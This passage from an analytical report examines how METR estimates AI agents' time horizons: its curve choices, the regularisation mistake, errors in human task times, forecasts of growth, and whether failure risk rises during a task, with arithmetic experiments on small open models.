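The gains were largest for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest agents, Models 1 and 2 and the shared-slope logistic almost coincide. Comparisons for single agents were usually too noisy to show which curve fit better, and the advantage became clear only when Nguyen and Fithian pooled all the agents. The advantage was most consistent at success rates above 40%. Their better curve therefore adds little to what is known about a current agent's chance of success on tasks far beyond its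 horizon.

This finding matters for long tasks mainly as a warning that the straight-line relationship could fail there too. It failed in a range where METR has plenty of tasks, and researchers noticed only once they fitted a curve that could bend. Nguyen and Fithian illustrate how it could fail on longer tasks with a hypothetical curve that becomes flat beyond tasks that take a person a day.

Suppose that difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 450 hours, a 15-fold range like that of the real flat stretch. An agent with a 30-hour horizon would then complete nearly half of month-long tasks, whereas the log-logistic and Weibull curves with the slopes used above predict 20% and 16%. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply over that range, both estimates would be too high.

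Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks. Checks that assume a straight line won't reveal a bend.

### Which curves are still in contention

On METR's tasks, the constant-hazard curve does clearly worse than the other two formulas. Hamilton's estimates of κ, the slopes of recent agents, and the shared slope that predicts best all imply a more gradual decline. These findings are not independent, because they come from overlapping data and all measure the same slope. But the difference from the constant-hazard curve's slope is large, and for Opus 4.6 it remains even without the agent's failures on short tasks. The constant-hazard curve still describes the Project Euler results reasonably well, so its poor performance on METR's mix of tasks may not extend to narrower ones.

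Fitted curves also seem to predict better when all agents share one slope than when each agent has its own. Both METR and Nguyen and Fithian found this, although METR uses separate slopes for its standard horizons.

Neither the log-logistic nor the Weibull curve has clearly outperformed the other. Hamilton found almost no difference in fit, and METR found almost none in prediction. The fixed-slope logistic outperformed the Weibull curve in METR's comparison, but this wasn't a fair test of the two formulas. The Weibull curve had a separate κ for each agent, so the logistic may have done better only because it had fewer parameters to estimate. A fairer comparison would use a Weibull curve with one κ for all agents, which neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian tried.

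Hamilton, METR, and Nguyen and Fithian also finished their comparisons before Kinniment and colleagues published the first TH2 results in November. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the matched log-logistic and Weibull curves give success rates of 32% and 31% at 30 hours, just beyond the longest task in the data those comparisons used.

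## How much do estimates near the longest tasks depend on the analysis?

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon on METR's list in March 2026, at about 12 hours, and no task in TH1.1 took people more than 30 hours. METR used Opus 4.6 as the main example in its note on modelling assumptions because its results depended most on the analysis. Reasonable choices of curve changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about 2, and generally changed other agents' horizons less.

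METR also tried changing the tasks and their human times. The table shows the effect of each change on its own. (The figures marked "about" follow from percentage changes that METR gives.)

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None (standard log-logistic fit) | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Weibull curve | about 11.2 hours |
| One slope for all agents | about 8.4 hours |
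| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counts as a pass | 9 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counts as longer than eight hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The Weibull curve gives nearly the same 50% horizon as the log-logistic. The steepness of the fitted curve matters much more, and results on tasks far from the horizon can change it.

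### Why passing more easy tasks lowers the horizon

Counting every run on a short task as a pass makes the fitted curve steeper, and the steepening takes three hours off this agent's 50% horizon. METR's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope β of about 0.6 for the real data. For the altered data, β is about 0.97 if the new 80% horizon is 2 hours 10 minutes. (METR says only that it is over two hours.)

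The steeper curve predicts that the agent fails about 0.2% of one-minute tasks, so the agent's real failures on easy tasks would greatly lower that curve's likelihood. Fitting the real data therefore gives the flatter curve, which predicts a 2% failure rate on one-minute tasks.

The agent's results on tasks of a few hours limit how far the curve can move there. The two curves cross at a little under six hours, where both predict about 61% success. From that point the flat curve takes until 12 hours to fall to 50%, and the steep one takes until nine. In general, if the data fix the log-odds of success at L for tasks of length t₀, the horizon is

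h = t₀·e^(L/β).

Here L is about 0.44, so a larger β gives a shorter horizon.

Longer tasks could have prevented this. The flat curve predicts 22% success on 100-hour tasks, and the steep curve predicts 9%. If METR had tested Opus 4.6 on several dozen such tasks and it had failed nearly all of them, the flat curve would have fitted those results badly. Without such tasks, the data included little to offset the failures on easy ones.

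For an agent with a one-hour horizon, many tasks are shorter than the horizon and many are longer. Its curve pivots close to the 50% point, so the slope has little effect on the estimated horizon. This is probably why the change substantially lowered the horizon only for Opus 4.6. TH2, the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, has longer tasks, but the same problem can return for agents whose horizons approach the length of its longest tasks.

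The failures that most affect the estimates are probably on tasks that take people several minutes. When METR dropped the single-step tasks that take people a few seconds, horizons changed by less than 10%.

### The regularisation mistake

The mistake that made METR's curves too flat until 3 March 2026 was a penalty on steep slopes. Instead of simply looking for the most likely h and β, the fitting program maximised

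C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularisation, and they use it to stop parameters from taking extreme values when data are scarce. In this case it pulled every agent's slope towards zero, which METR had no good reason to do.

The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak ones. Both effects follow from the formula above. A weak agent fails most of the suite, so the data fix its curve at a success rate below 50%, where L is negative. Flattening the curve then shortens the horizon.

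METR corrected the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The 50% horizons of recent agents fell by up to 20%. Aigazine reported METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate was 12 hours, with an interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the small penalty had added about 30 hours to the upper limit.

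### Five tasks at which one agent excelled

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, including all five from RE-Bench. AI companies could have trained their models on these, despite METR's request not to, so METR refitted the curves using only the private tasks. Most agents' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%.

The RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its runs on four of them. Opus 4.6 passed every run on three of the four and 86% on the other.

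Cheating doesn't seem to explain this. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks reward optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this.

Both horizons are therefore legitimate. The twelve-hour estimate is for a pool of long tasks that includes a fair amount of optimisation, and the seven-hour estimate is for a pool with less. Five tasks can affect this agent's horizon so much because they make up about a sixth of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, though only 2% of the whole suite.

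### Errors in the human times

To measure the errors in the human times, METR compared different people's successful attempts at the same task, and researchers' estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

Averaging several successful attempts makes the estimate of a task's length more accurate. By METR's figures, the geometric mean of three should be within a factor of 1.8 about 80% of the time. But most of the longest tasks have no successful attempts to average. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports, for example, that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

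Even if estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the tasks at the long end will mostly be overestimates. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that really take 10 hours and 12 that really take 30. Half of the labels are right, a quarter are three times too high, and a quarter are three times too low. Then 19 tasks have labels of 30 hours or more:

- 10 really take 10 hours, and have labels of 30.
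- 6 really take 30 hours, and have the right label.
- 3 really take 30 hours, and have labels of 90.

Of the 19 tasks labelled longest, 13 have overestimated lengths and none have underestimated lengths. The tasks with underestimated lengths are still in the suite, but they appear among the shorter tasks. This happens whenever someone selects the highest values from noisy data.

When a task's time label is too long, an agent that completes it gets credit for more human time than the work involves, which probably makes the 50% horizons of the strongest agents too long. Labeling errors also make 80% horizons too short. If a two-hour task is labeled as ten minutes, for example, agents will often fail it where the curve predicts success, and the fitted curve becomes flatter.

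To limit the effect of exaggerated task lengths, METR first tried labeling every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced recent agents' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, and affected older agents and 80% horizons less. Lowering the labels would shorten horizons even if the original labels were right. But some agents' horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated labels can't fully explain the long horizons. The cap also doesn't correct exaggerated labels below eight hours, such as a six-hour label on a task that really takes two.

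METR's second method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but it's easy to add more and see what happens:

1. METR multiplied the human times by random factors, with a spread that matched the errors it thought were already there. The factors varied more for estimated times than for measured ones.
2. It made 200 altered data sets for each amount of added error, and fitted the success curves to each.
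3. It fitted a trend to the resulting horizons, in which each further dose of error multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
4. It followed the trend backwards by one dose, to where there would be no error at all.

For Opus 4.6, the fitted factor was about 1.57. Dividing 11 hours 59 minutes by this gives the corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes.

The last step extrapolates into a range where METR has no data, and the simulated results varied widely. Adding error once sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR couldn't rule out a true correction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

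METR then combined SIMEX with other curves.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | Corrected, private tasks only | 80% horizon, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Log-logistic with one slope for all agents | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
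| Weibull | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min | 1 h 14 min |

The correction brings the curves closer together, reducing the ratio of the longest 50% horizon to the shortest from 1.4 to 1.15. This suggests that some of the disagreement between the curves comes from mislabelled tasks. The shared slope hardly changes, perhaps because it is estimated from all the agents' data, so errors at the long end affect it less. This stability is a modest argument for the shared slope, in addition to its better predictions.

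### What happens when failed human attempts count

Including failed human attempts is another correction that makes horizons longer. METR leaves them out because, according to its note on the method's limitations, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If they were included, a person who gave up after six hours would count as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Survival analysis routinely treats patients who leave a medical study early the same way.

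Leaving out people's failed attempts can make tasks of very different lengths look similar. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes 1 to 100. If both get a measured time, the two times will be about the same, presumably because the people who would have needed 60 or 80 hours never finish.

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler posted a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that counted the failed attempts, which raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same range applied to Opus 4.6, it would undo most of the SIMEX correction, raising the estimate from 7.6 hours to between 10 and 11. Multiplying the two corrections is crude, since both concern the same human times. But the result shows that 12 hours isn't obviously too high, even though every change METR tried lowered it.

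ErnestScribbler also allowed for random uncertainty in the human times, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. The increase is small because the choice of tasks already makes the intervals wide. Errors in the same direction matter more. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

Errors like this can come from conventions as well as mistakes. Using the ordinary average of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would raise human times by about 25%. METR also expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired. A figure of 12 hours therefore depends on who was timed and how their times were averaged.

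Growth rates depend much less on the analysis. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the growth from one agent to the next stays the same.

Errors that increase with task length could affect the growth rate, but mostly over short periods. Suppose the horizon of Opus 4.6 is really 8 hours instead of the estimated 12, while shorter horizons are correct. Growth from an early agent's five minutes would then be 6.6 doublings instead of 7.2, only 8% less. But growth from Opus 4.5's five hours would be 0.7 doublings instead of 1.3. Tom Cunningham of METR has similarly argued that, because most of the longer tasks lack baselines, a systematic error in their estimated times could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

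ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, the newest agents' horizons have grown faster than METR's figures show.

### Average tasks and random tasks

Tasks of the same length would differ in difficulty even if METR knew every human time exactly, which makes an 80% horizon ambiguous. In February 2026 Moss fitted METR's data with an item response model in which difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time but also varies randomly among tasks of the same length. In the updated version of the post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

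Moss distinguishes two kinds of 80% horizon:

- **Typical:** the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length.
- **Marginal:** the length at which an agent completes 80% of tasks picked at random.

The two horizons are equal at a 50% success rate, because harder tasks lower the average success rate by as much as easier ones raise it. At 80%, harder tasks lower it by more. For example, an agent with a five-hour horizon might have an 80% chance of completing a 110-minute task of average difficulty. Its chance would fall by 48 percentage points, to 32%, on a task one standard deviation harder, but rise by only 17 points, to 97%, on a task one standard deviation easier. Its success rate on random 110-minute tasks is therefore below 80%, so its marginal 80% horizon is shorter than 110 minutes.

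Moss estimated that typical 80% horizons are roughly ten or more times as long as marginal ones. For the newest agent in the first version of the analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 48 seconds, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and overstate what agents can do on random tasks by about ten times.

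Thomas Kwa of METR, first author of its original study, pointed out in the comments that METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length. Its fit uses, for example, every run on tasks of about an hour, easy or hard, so its horizons are closer to the marginal kind. Alex Barry, a METR statistician who wrote its note on modelling assumptions, agreed. A model that gives each task its own difficulty needs an extra step to average over the tasks, but in METR's simpler fit the variation in difficulty has already flattened the curve.

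Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that a fit could capture the marginal horizon properly without the averaging.

Kwa couldn't say why Moss's marginal horizon was as low as five minutes. Barry suspected it was because Moss had treated estimated human times like measured ones, which makes errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty. Barry's Bayesian model handled tasks with estimated and measured times separately, and its 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice METR's.

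A rough calculation also suggests that five minutes is too low. Suppose difficulty is normally distributed with the spread Moss found, and the agent with the five-hour horizon follows a log-logistic curve with β = 1.4 on tasks of average difficulty. Its marginal 80% horizon is then about 56 minutes, fairly close to METR's 42 minutes. Most of the remaining gap must come from something else in Moss's model, which also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones.

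In the same calculation, averaging over tasks reduces the slope from 1.4 to about 0.83, almost exactly the shared slope that predicted best in METR's comparison. This supports Barry's argument that METR's fit absorbs the variation. Nguyen and Fithian did the averaging explicitly, and their curves for the strongest agents closely match the shared-slope logistic, which also supports the argument.

### Forecasts of growth

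The title of Moss's post refers to a near-tie between four trends in how agents' ability grows over time, so it is not evidence about whether a single agent's success curve is log-logistic or Weibull.

The table gives each trend's forecast, as Moss's average predicted date for an agent that can do tasks that take a person a month.

| Trend in ability | 50% success | 80% success on random tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
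| Linear (horizons grow exponentially) | September 2028 | October 2030 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic (growth speeds up) | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | not given |

The linear trend reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032, and the quadratic trend reaches it in December 2029. Moss takes this horizon from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding. Kwa objected that some of the trends would fit badly if Moss included METR's data back to 2019. Moss then refitted the trends to all the data, and their scores were even closer together.

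The linear trend's forecast looks too late. Faisal reported a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of work around the middle of 2027. That is before the linear trend's 95% interval, which starts in March 2028, but within the intervals for the quadratic and power-law trends. This is evidence for faster growth, but the 40-hour figure comes from a different suite, so it doesn't show which trend is right.

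### Do the published intervals cover all this?

In METR's note, Barry concludes that most reasonable changes to the analysis leave an agent's horizon inside its published interval, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method. Every change in the first table keeps Opus 4.6's horizon inside its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But the upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one, so an estimate can change a lot and still fall inside the interval.

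Changes to the analysis can also add up. With only the private tasks and a correction for errors in the human times, two of the four curves give a horizon slightly below 5.3 hours. Where METR's original 95% intervals are narrower, better methods sometimes give estimates outside them, as Nguyen and Fithian's did for some agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

For the 50% horizon, Barry still seems right that the limited sample of tasks and runs creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Reasonable curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 1.5, while the interval from resampling tasks and runs extends from less than half the estimate to more than five times it. The choice of curve would also matter less if there were more long tasks. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable, since the agents attempt the same tasks and the same ones tend to be hard for all of them.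 Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new agent is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The case is weaker for 80% horizons. The choice of curve alone changes Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two, and estimates from Barry's and Moss's Bayesian models differ by a factor of more than ten on nearly the same data.

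## Would more single-attempt data show how failure risk changes during a task?

If METR had thousands of perfectly timed tasks at every length and ran an agent once on each, it would know that agent's success curve almost exactly. It still wouldn't know whether the agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task.

Ord drew this kind of conclusion from Hamilton's estimates of κ, writing that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". But a success curve compares different tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in risk. Zhao works out the consequences.

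Whether failure risk rises or falls during a task matters to anyone who manages an agent. Splitting the work into short tasks should prevent some failures if the risk rises, but would cause more if it falls.

### Risky tasks and safe tasks

In a hypothetical set of tasks, half the tasks of every length are risky and half are safe. The agent's half-life is one hour on risky tasks and eight hours on safe ones. Its hazard stays constant during each task, at 1.16% per human-minute on risky tasks and 0.14% on safe ones.

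| Task length | Success on risky tasks | Success on safe tasks | Average success | Hazard per minute, calculated from the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 0.50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 0.38% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 0.23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 0.15% |

The calculated hazard falls by more than three quarters, although the hazard is constant in every task, because the agent's successes come increasingly from safe tasks. Risky tasks account for half of the successes at very short lengths, but only 8% at four hours. Between one and four hours, the average success rate declines about as fast as a Weibull curve with κ = 0.74, which is within the range Hamilton found for leading agents.

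Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. If frail people die young, the death rate among survivors can fall even while each survivor's own risk rises. Demographers call the unobserved multiplier on a person's hazard "frailty". In the example, the risky tasks have eight times the frailty of the safe ones.

Attempting more tasks once each would make the average column more accurate, but it wouldn't separate the two columns before it, because one pass or fail isn't enough to tell whether a task is risky.

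### Which hazards could produce a given curve?

Zhao's result that constant hazards can average out to a log-logistic curve is easy to check when β = 1. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ, and λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate is then

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · h·e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

which is METR's formula with β = 1. Other distributions of λ give the curves with lower β. No mixture of constant hazards gives a β above 1, because that curve's hazard rises at first, and mixing constant hazards can only make the average hazard fall. Weibull curves with κ of 1 or less are also mixtures of constant hazards.

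Comparing an agent's 80% and 50% horizons shows which case applies. On a log-logistic curve, β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. By Zhao's estimates, that was true of nine of the ten strongest agents in TH1.1.

This weakens Ord's plausibility argument for the Weibull curve, because a log-logistic curve can arise just as naturally from minute-by-minute survival if tasks differ in risk.

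Zhao then allows the hazard to change during a task. In this frailty model, the agent's chance of completing a particular task is

p = exp(−Z·(t/s)^k),

where Z is the task's frailty, s sets the time scale, and k is the shape of the hazard within the task. The hazard rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Frailty can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for tasks of every length.

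In this model, a log-logistic curve with slope β can arise from any k of at least β, but not from a smaller k. For a Weibull curve, k must be at least κ. Differences between tasks always flatten the average curve, so the curve for a single task must be at least as steep as the average.

For example, an agent with β = 0.8 could have a falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2) hazard with the same success curve. When Zhao simulated tasks whose hazards were constant but differed from task to task, a Weibull fit to single runs gave κ = 0.53. An analyst who took that number as the within-task shape would have wrongly concluded that the hazard fell steeply during each task.

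A success curve can therefore be evidence that the hazard rises, since β can exceed 1 only if k does. But in this model, no log-logistic or Weibull curve can show that the hazard falls, however accurately METR measures the curve.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs show how much tasks differ. If an agent has probability p of completing a task, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent:

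p² = exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k).

So two runs on a task are as likely to both succeed as one run is to succeed on a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same frailty. This remains true after averaging over all tasks. On a graph with log₂ of human time on the horizontal axis, the curve for "two runs both succeed" is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k.

In the example with risky and safe tasks, k is 1, so the shift should be one doubling of length. When the tasks are one hour long, two runs both succeed 25% of the time on risky tasks and 84% of the time on safe ones, for an average of about 55%. This matches the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks.

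The shift distinguishes hazards that look the same in single-run data. The table shows what would happen on tasks at the 50% horizon of an agent with β = 0.8.

| Hazard during a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

The more often runs on the same task agree, the higher k must be. If the agent always passed half of the tasks and always failed the other half, both figures would be 50% and the shift would be zero. The agreement between METR's repeated runs makes fit scores overconfident, but it also helps to estimate k.

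Zhao shows that even if the hazard doesn't follow this exact formula, the shift is at least one doubling whenever the average hazard up to each point never grows during a task. A shift clearly below one doubling is therefore evidence against a constant or falling hazard. This assumes that runs of the same task succeed or fail independently. If a server fault made several runs fail together, their outcomes would match too often, and the hazard would seem to rise.

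### The prefix assumption

Even with repeated runs, METR's data record only whether each run passed or failed at the end. To treat k as the shape of the hazard during a task, a researcher has to assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as a separate task made up of only those steps (the prefix assumption).

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.5% per minute on one-hour tasks and a constant 1% per minute on four-hour tasks, perhaps because longer tasks have longer instructions and more files. It would complete 74% of the one-hour tasks and 9% of the four-hour tasks.

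Suppose instead that the hazard follows the same course in every task, staying at 0.5% per minute for the first hour and about 1.17% after that. The agent again completes 74% and 9%. The hazard rises during a task in this second case but not in the first. Repeating the runs can't distinguish the two cases, because each task has the same chance of success in both.

Zhao proves that this problem is general. If making a task longer never raises the agent's chance of completing it, there is a model that satisfies the prefix assumption and gives exactly the same end-of-task results. No statistic calculated from those results can therefore show that the assumption is false.

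Some results would contradict the assumption, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks. Repeated runs can reveal contradictions that single runs miss. Suppose an agent always passes half of the 24-step problems and always fails the rest, but has a 50% chance of passing each 48-step problem. Single runs would show a success rate of about 50% at both lengths. If the agent tried each problem twice, it would pass both times on 50% of the short problems and about 25% of the long ones. That can't happen if the long problems start with steps of the same difficulty as the short ones.

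Testing the assumption usually requires a checkpoint partway through the task. Researchers can build tasks of different lengths that begin the same way, then record whether each run is still correct at a fixed step.

Running the same problem at two lengths is better still. If the assumption holds and the runs are independent, an agent is equally likely to do better on the short or the long version of each problem. Researchers can then calculate exactly how likely an imbalance would be by chance.

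### Running the same problem at two lengths

Zhao ran this test with a simple arithmetic task. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the previous result by the next number on one list and adds the next number on the other. All the results are single digits. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem.

Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs of each problem at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Zhao chose the main tests before seeing each experiment's results, but didn't file the plans with an outside registry.

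In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but only 573 did when it had 48. Runs did worse on the longer version of 65 of the 100 problems, better on 17, and equally well on 18.

| Experiment | Lengths in steps | Drop in success on the shared steps (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
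| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The two replications used the same 100 problems. Part of the drop for gpt-oss-20b came from 69 long runs that gave no readable answer. Even if all of those runs are counted as correct on the shared steps, the drop is still at least 22.8 points.

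With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of the runs that reached them when the task was 24 steps long, but in 13.4% when it was 48 steps long. There was almost no difference in the first 18 steps.

To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists reduced success by 11.5 points, even though they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt. Asking for more results reduced it by 1.3 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The instruction to stop at step 24 seemed to help slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more results explained about a third.

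The hazard also rose during these tasks. If it were constant, a problem's chance of reaching step 48 without an error would be the square of its chance of reaching step 24. In the pilot, the chance of reaching step 48 was on average about 50 percentage points lower than that square. This comparison uses two checkpoints in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

End-of-task results exaggerated how much the hazard rose during a task. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, they gave k = 7.5, while checkpoints within each run gave 4.2. The end-of-task estimate was higher in all five of Zhao's comparisons. Part of the apparent rise came from longer tasks being harder throughout.

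When Zhao supplied the correct 24th result and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, the failure rate for each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as at the start of a short task. Restarting this way in real work would require someone to check the intermediate result.

These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails on METR's tasks. They used two fairly small models and one artificial task, in which the model wrote out an answer without using tools or getting feedback. A step of single-digit arithmetic also has no obvious equivalent in minutes of human work.

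### Evidence from other step-by-step tests

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts.

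Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the attempt went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. But the hazard is the risk of a first failure, so what happens after a mistake doesn't affect it.

Even when all their earlier answers were correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard rose. Under the same condition, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, so their hazard hardly changed over those turns. Earlier mistakes had no effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

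*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office-style software work, suggests a different pattern. It tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of requests to online services. Agents attempted short jobs separately and in chains of up to 20. Based on their success rates on the separate jobs, agents would have completed 41% of the 20-job chains if failures had been independent, but they completed 74%.

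Later jobs in a chain lower the success rate less than expected. This looks like a falling hazard, but Wan and colleagues give two other explanations. The scoring program checks only the last job and the earlier results relevant to it, so an agent can pass a chain without passing every job in it. Also, a model that handles the early jobs in a chain tends to handle the later ones.

Most failures also came at the end of the chains. In 77% of failed runs, the agent did all the required work but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the nine simulated workplaces, so they may reflect something unusual about those jobs.

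Recording every step doesn't fully remove the problem of frailty, because runs on the same task can differ too. An agent may choose a good plan early in one run and a bad one in another. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the hazard measured at a step is an average over the runs that survived until then. If the runs with bad plans fail first, the measured hazard can drop without any single run becoming safer.

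### METR's repeated runs

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's public data, using 33 agents from TH1.0 and 20 from TH1.1, and found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. No agent's 95% interval for k was entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses. Zhao points out that the method failed to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than finding evidence against one.

For the strongest agents, the estimates pointed towards a rising hazard. On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of succeeding in both of two runs matched its single-run success rate on tasks only 28% longer, whereas a constant hazard would require tasks twice as long. This implies a k of about 2.8, so the hazard would more than triple whenever the time spent on a task doubled. Claude Opus 4.5's single-run curve, however, has a slope β of 0.8, which looks like a falling hazard if all tasks are equally risky.

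The next table shows how many agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1, out of those for which Zhao could make an estimate.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks with at least two runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of four hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
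| Only tasks with human baselines | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | none estimable | 0 of 6 |

The second row allows for the possibility that runs failed together because METR launched them together. Zhao put runs in separate batches if they started more than an hour apart. A direct test found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more often, but the test was weak. In simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1, it detected that correlation at most 13% of the time.

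In TH1.1, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when only baselined tasks are used. Some of this may be because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the agents Zhao could analyse, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with baselined tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. (A constant hazard gives 1.)

The estimated rise is stronger for all tasks together than for either group separately. Combining two different groups may have created part of the rise, since the longest tasks mostly lack baselines. But the median for estimated tasks covers fewer agents, and Zhao couldn't identify the cause. Random errors in the human times would probably make a rising hazard harder to detect.

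The results also depend on the log-logistic formula, on task frailty having the same distribution at every length, and on the prefix assumption. In Zhao's experiments, the first steps were harder in longer tasks. If the same is true of METR's tasks, the estimates of k are too high, and the hazard within each task might not rise at all.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time suggests that the prefix assumption doesn't hold exactly in METR's data. If the short tasks were as hard as the beginnings of the long ones, an agent that got through the first two minutes would almost never fail in the next 28. It seems more likely that the first two minutes of a 30-minute task are easier than a 2-minute task. If so, the assumption would fail over that range in the opposite direction from Zhao's experiments.

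The anonymous paper *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it uses METR's repeated runs to estimate how frailty varies between tasks without assuming a formula for the distribution, and its corrected values of k are above 1.

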